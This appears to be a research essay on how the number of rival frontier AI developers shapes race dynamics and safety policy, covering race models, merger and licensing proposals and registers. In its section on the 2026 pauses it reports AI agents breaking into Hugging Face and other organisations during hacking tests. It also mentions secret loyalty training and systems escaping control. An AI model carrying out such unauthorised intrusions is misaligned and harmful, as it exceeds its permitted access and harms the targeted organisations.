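A project with an undisclosed method could matter more than all the visible ones combined. If SSI's method had put it three months ahead of the apparent leader, SSI alone would count as 4.5 rivals level with the leader in the more decisive race above, while the seven known rivals together count as about one. If the method doesn't work, SSI counts for almost nothing. The leader can include SSI in its count of rivals without knowing which of these is true.

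The number of projects can also overstate the competition. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many projects shared staff or a parent organisation, or worked together. Two projects that share researchers are likely to know each other's methods and make the same mistakes, so they may be closer to one rival than two.

### What do the developers' safety policies say about rivals?

Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause development.

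Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and so does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

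Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

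The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy also let the company revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that its promise was binding. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that was appropriate.

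Other developers have written similar conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

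These conditions concern a developer's lead and its rivals' safeguards. None depends directly on the number of rivals, so a company that discovered four more wouldn't have to change anything. But additional rivals make some of the conditions more likely to be met. OpenAI's condition requires only one careless release, which is more likely when more companies could make one. A significant lead is also rarer when there are many rivals, if capability is distributed as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

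A promise to slow down only if every rival does the same is the kind of commitment most sensitive to the number of AI projects. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026 and predicts that at least one rival will always refuse. The pledge could be a serious offer if there were only one rival, but if there are seven, a single refusal cancels it, and the company would also need to know that it had no other rivals.

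### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, when each had at least seven rivals within about a year of the frontier. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

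Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after more trouble with its agents.

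From outside, much of the industry appeared to have slowed down together. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a yellow-flag period in a motor race, when nobody may overtake. He added that the companies had made no formal agreement.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. Neither reason concerns the number of companies. He also urged every frontier company to act as though the attack had happened to it.

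If they did, the number of companies would matter much less than when each decides separately. The earlier example illustrated this with an alarming accident that makes every team careful at once. The incidents may also have changed what the companies stood to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing more easily when they face a higher risk of disaster.

The companies' employees were more worried about competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to deliberately slow AI development. Ilya Sutskever, who founded SSI, added a comment, so even the head of a very secretive project was willing to discuss a common pace. The statement doesn't distinguish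 pressure caused by the number of competitors from pressure caused by how close they are.

Amodei's three-step September plan required Anthropic to do little alone that would weaken its position in the race. Anthropic took the first step alone by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The company has to spend money and give up some secrecy to do this, but it doesn't have to fall behind. The other steps, which include limits on the speed of progress, would depend on other companies and governments. He thought that if companies slowed down together, they could gain time without giving up their commercial advantage.

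The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that their companies kept launching products. Anthropic released new models on 28 September and 7 October, and OpenAI and Google also launched products that month. A company can support pacing and still launch products, for instance by selling a cheaper version of an existing model while it delays a more dangerous one. But these launches show that public support for pacing is weak evidence of lower competitive pressure.

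A slowdown might also be good business for the leading AI companies. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' view that it could entrench the largest developers just as many others were trying to catch up. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. A leading company could support a slowdown to protect the public or to protect its profits, so we can't infer its motive from its support alone.

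### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence, because no accident seems to have caused it. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had announced the delay in a sequel to his September essay. He said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no safety or security incident led to the decision.

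A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. In the invented example of seven rivals, if the delay sets the leader's whole programme back by six weeks and the others keep going, every rival's weight doubles in the more decisive race. The leader's effective number of rivals then rises from about one to about two, as it would if a second, equally advanced project joined the race for each existing rival. In the less decisive race, the effective number rises from 3.4 to 4.2.

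A company that accepts this loss to improve its safety isn't acting as if competition left it no choice. But Anthropic also had the top-scoring public model at the time. In the race models, a developer with a clear lead can take more precautions, and Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar allowance. The delay fits the view that the lead matters, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done in third place.

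Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and outsiders won't be able to check when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing and warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that some date probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. If investors had seen six weeks as a serious loss of position, the shares might have fallen.

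Critics who wanted a longer slowdown also argued about the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes that the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei does. They could settle much of this disagreement by finding out how quickly Chinese developers would catch up, without knowing how many there are. One capable rival that refused to join a slowdown of several years would be enough to cause the problem Lifland describes.

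In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had thought it worthwhile to start a careful AI company. He wrote that how AI is built "matters enormously" in a world with "a sizable number of actors" that can build it. If only one organisation could build advanced AI and it chose not to, nobody would build it, but if many can, one company that stays out may change little. The number of rivals could therefore have influenced the decision to enter the race without affecting how fast the company then moved.

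### How much safety work do developers do?

The best measure of competitive pressure would be how much safety work companies do, such as how many weeks they spend testing each model and how many people do the testing. Outsiders have only scattered figures on this, and most of those for 2026 come from Anthropic.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company also adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had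 held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei thought the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months as a result.

The Mythos figure is the most informative of these, since it gives both the length of the delay and a rough idea of what the company lost. The staffing figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many people stayed on capability work. If the company hired 200 new capability researchers in the same months, the share of its effort devoted to safety might have fallen. Vulnerabilities vary so much in importance that 18,000 of them could mean a large or modest improvement in security.

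Outside evaluators could eventually provide better figures, but thezvi reports that developers haven't given them the full access they promised. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and sharing everything turned out to be expensive and inconvenient. A developer with more rivals has more reason to fear a leak, so competition may reduce outsiders' ability to measure safety work as well as the work itself.

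Amodei also describes how rivals can make each other safer. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This requires at least one rival that wants to hire the same people. Extra rivals could strengthen the effect by giving recruits more employers to compare, or weaken it if some of them attract people who don't care about safety. Amodei admits that being in the lead gives a company more of this influence but also speeds up the field.

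### Can we separate the number from everything else?

The developers near the front in June 2026 had another known rival by September, because Jeff Dean had launched Discovery Loop. They were also showing more restraint by then, but the Hugging Face attack and the faster progress that worried Amodei are much more likely explanations for this than the added rival.

The number of rivals also tends to rise for reasons that affect developers directly. When investors expect larger profits from AI, they fund more companies and give existing ones more money and more reason to hurry. If the existing companies then test their models less, the new rivals may not be the cause. Comparing companies has a similar problem. Anthropic and a Chinese developer face nearly the same list of projects, but they differ in their lead, their access to chips and the laws they must obey.

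A better test would need a project that other developers discovered on a known date, some time after it began, without learning anything about its methods or results. Researchers could then compare how long each developer tested its models before and after the discovery, though they would need the developers' internal testing schedules. No such case seems to have become public in 2026. SSI's deal with Nvidia in July doesn't qualify, because rivals already knew that SSI existed.

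## Could changing or hiding the number of projects reduce the pressure?

Armstrong and colleagues say the "most helpful intervention" for reducing the number of teams is encouraging groups to merge. A government could also limit who enters the race, control what developers learn about the number of rivals, or make losing to a rival less damaging so that the number matters less.

### Merging projects

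In the original race model, the benefit of a merger depends on which teams merge. Suppose there are five teams that know each other's capabilities, with $\mu$ and enmity both 1. The top team's lead averages one-sixth, and the risk of disaster is 83%. Any merger of two teams leaves four. If the two most capable teams merge, and the new team is only as capable as the better of them, its lead over the team that was third averages one-third and the risk falls to 67%. If the two least capable teams merge instead, the lead doesn't change and the risk stays at 83%.

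A merger of the two leaders is also the kind a government would be most likely to block, because US law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

The most ambitious proposal is to combine every Western project into one. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that this would probably do more harm than good. It predicts that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it might still compete and regulation could also restrain separate companies. Separate companies also have some reasons to be careful that a single project would lack. For instance, they can examine each other's systems for faults, or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

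Merging the West's AI projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. A single project could pool the West's computing power and build a longer lead, which would give it time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the West's models. The American missile build-up of the 1960s probably provoked a similar response from the Soviet Union. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause when a pause would help most.

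Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have similar systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and would probably work closely with the US government. This might make it easier for a small group inside the project to seize power, for example by secretly training the AI to obey them.

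Critics of this conclusion argue that each extra project is another chance to build a system that escapes human control. Merging projects helps only if the merged project builds fewer dangerous systems than the separate ones would have. Some critics expect a single project to slow AI development a lot, which would leave more time for safety work but could also shorten the lead over China.

Much of the disagreement is about whether misaligned AI or concentrated power is the greater danger. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. They accept that this risk might still outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They say they could also be wrong if a government can protect one project from theft but not several.

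Forethought suggests a central project that would handle only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then have to share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers having several governments develop AGI together. If China took part, the project would be less likely to provoke it, but the members would have to trust each other with the technology they were racing to build. If China stayed out, it might respond as it would to a purely Western project.

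### Agreeing to slow down instead

Companies could get some of the benefits of a merger by agreeing to slow down together, but this may also break competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that such a deal could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

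In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Current and former antitrust officials mostly replied that the law already allows genuine safety cooperation, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq notes that this policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. So companies can probably compare safety findings with little legal risk, but an agreement to slow down remains risky.

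Lawyers were still debating the question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough. Until someone settles it, a company that doesn't want to slow down can cite competition law as a reason to refuse.

### Limiting who can enter

A government could keep the number of projects from growing by requiring a licence to train the largest models, or by restricting the supply of chips. Bostrom points out that governments have some control over computing power, but much less over who makes a breakthrough in algorithms. Chip controls would therefore work better against projects that rely on scale than against a project with an undisclosed method that needs few chips.

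Critics say such limits protect the companies already in the race. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

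A limit on entry could reduce the risk, although it would certainly benefit incumbents. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, fewer teams usually take more precautions. But in the Tullock contest, reducing the number of players from nine to five makes each one spend about 60% more. A limit might therefore lead the remaining developers to take more care with each system but also to build systems faster. It would also make winning more valuable by protecting the winner's profits from newcomers.

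A limit matters most when it keeps out projects that would start near the front. In the earlier example, the leader has four American rivals three months behind and three Chinese rivals seven months behind. If tighter chip controls pushed the Chinese developers back to nine months, the leader's effective number of rivals would fall from 3.4 to 3.1 in the less decisive race and would hardly change in the more decisive one. Keeping out one newcomer level with the leader would prevent an increase of one in either race. But regulators would struggle to recognise such a newcomer in advance if no outsider knew its methods.

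Licences could instead set safety conditions without limiting the number of projects. Forethought suggests requiring every project to get approval from a central body before it trains a significantly more capable system. Newcomers could still enter, but no developer could get ahead by skipping a precaution the body required. Small companies would probably find it harder than large ones to pay for the required tests, so even this kind of licence could favour incumbents.

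### Open models and new rivals

Developers can also create capable rivals by publishing their work. Bostrom explains why openness particularly helps small teams. Suppose that advanced AI requires three new ideas, and that a small team has a 10% chance of finding each one while a large team has a 50% chance. The small team then has a 0.1% chance of finding all three, and the large team 12.5%. If other researchers have already published two of the ideas, the teams' chances rise to 10% and 50%. The large team is still more likely to succeed, but the small team is now a serious rival.

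*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models why a developer would publish something that helps its competitors. It assumes that each developer wants to maximise its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. Outsiders may improve an open AI model or fix its bugs, and the reputation gained from releasing it may help the developer recruit. But rivals can also learn from it. The developer gains from the release if it adds more to the developer's own progress than to its best rival's.

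A developer that is behind has more reason to do this, because the leader probably has little to learn from it. For an invented example, suppose the third-placed developer releases its model while the other two keep theirs closed:

| | Progress if nobody releases a model | Progress if the third developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 10.5 |
| Second | 8 | 10 |
| Third | 5 | 6 |

The third developer benefits from releasing its model because its distance to the leader falls from 5 to 4.5. The second developer learns the most from the release, and its distance to the leader falls from 2 to 0.5. One developer's release can therefore make the race between two others closer. Many Chinese developers are behind the American leaders and release open-weight models, which fits this reasoning, though they may have other motives.

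The model has a fixed number of developers, so it doesn't cover companies that start up because an open AI model is available. It also leaves out safety and assumes that developers know how much everyone would gain from each release. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest studying what happens when they don't know this. A developer that doesn't know its rivals' methods would have trouble judging how useful its AI model would be to them.

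A government could restrict the release of the most capable models to prevent new rivals from catching up. Bostrom counters that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. Forethought considers requiring the leading project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would keep the leader from becoming too dominant, but also shrink the lead that lets it take precautions.

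### What will New York's register count?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give the state an official list of some developers from January 2027. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a company has to register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in New York, has trained or started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

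New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what a developer has to file:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and any offices in New York;
- for a private company, anyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years, and for a public company, anyone who owns at least half;
- three people whom the state can contact.

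A developer must renew its filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes significantly. The state has to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law doesn't say whether the list will include the developers' owners, which could show whether apparently separate projects have a common owner.

Rivals will probably learn little new from the register. Companies with that much revenue are hard to miss, and the form doesn't cover technical approaches, capability or the number of separate projects within each company. The projects most likely to surprise a rival may not have to register. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it probably has little revenue, and Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion in funding doesn't count as revenue.

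A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The fine alone is too small to force a company with over $500 million in revenue to reveal itself. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take further action against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson wouldn't say how.

### Who should see the count?

A government could make its register more useful by dropping the revenue test and requiring every project above some level of computing power to report. It would then have to decide whether to publish the results.

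A public register would let developers plan for the rivals they actually have. Some would find that they had fewer than they feared and others that they had more, and in many contest models their responses cancel out on average. If developers usually overestimate the competition, as Hill and Stein found that structural biologists do, an accurate count might reduce the pressure. But a public register would also let investors and rival states find the projects, and an unexpected entry could start a new rush.

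With a confidential register, the government would know which projects to inspect and whom to invite to a pacing agreement, without announcing each newcomer. New York already collects information that it won't put on its public list. Infobae reports that large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such confidential reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Other states would then know more, but more people could leak the reports. Developers might also try to infer the number of projects from what the government announced or chose not to announce.

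With no register at all, the government would rely on the same incomplete evidence as everyone else.

Developers could hardly hide the industry's size from each other, because most newcomers reveal themselves when they raise money and hire. A government could decline to publish its own count of projects, but it couldn't stop a company from announcing itself to attract investors and staff. Hiding an individual project is more realistic than hiding the total number.

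Hiding even one project could make cooperation harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy about capability can interfere with building trust, and secrecy about a project's existence probably does too. In the earlier example with two developers, each tested fully only if it was at least 5/6 sure that its rival would. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its known rival will test fully, but suspects there is also a hidden project that won't. It will keep testing fully only if it thinks the chance of such a project is below about 12%.

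A government with a confidential register of projects could reduce this suspicion without publishing names. It could tell the members of a pacing agreement whether every project it knew of above a certain level of computing power had joined. This would reassure them only if they believed the register was complete, which would require inspections and records of chip sales as well as companies' reports. Foreign projects would be the hardest to include.

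### Making the number matter less

Governments could try to reduce enmity between projects instead of changing the number of projects. In the original race model, halving enmity offsets doubling the number of teams when nobody knows any team's capability.

Under a windfall clause, every developer promises in advance to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues call the promised share $\tau$. They also define a "donation enmity", written here as $w$, which measures how much a developer minds money going to those causes. It ranges from 0, if donating is as good as winning and keeping the money, to 1, if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

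$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}.$$

If $w$ is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% halves enmity. The winner keeps less, and much of its profit goes to causes the losers partly value. If there are eight teams, none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, $\mu$ is 1 and enmity starts at 1, the pledge lowers the risk of disaster from 87.5% to 75%. The race is still very dangerous, but every team has good reason to sign because its expected payoff rises from about 0.016 to 0.105.

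Firms have more to gain from the clause when they have more rivals. Bova and colleagues work out when firms would prefer a pledge of all their windfall profits to no clause, if they sign before learning each other's capabilities. A full pledge removes the effect of enmity, so every firm then takes every precaution. With $\mu=2$ and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives these limits:

| Number of firms | Highest donation enmity at which firms benefit |
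|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

With ten firms, each would benefit from a clause even if it would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes. Without a clause, the race is so dangerous that avoiding a disaster is worth giving up the profits.

A firm may become less willing to sign the clause once it knows it is ahead. If its lead already lets it take every precaution, the clause costs it money without making it safer. A leader with a shorter lead can still benefit. For example, if its lead allows a safety level of 0.5 and $w$ is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% would raise its safety level to 1 and its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Bova and colleagues find that firms that sign before learning everyone's capability would rarely prefer having no clause afterwards, though a leader might want a weaker one.

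Other firms also have to believe that the winner will pay, but the first company to build advanced AI might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. The clause covers profits, so it would do less to reassure a government that feared a rival's military power.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that firms don't leave the donations to others. Having more competitors gives each firm more reason to join, but also makes it more likely that one will refuse. Someone also has to decide who counts as a competitor. Nobody can ask an undiscovered project to sign, and a firm that suspects a hidden rival may doubt that everyone has signed.
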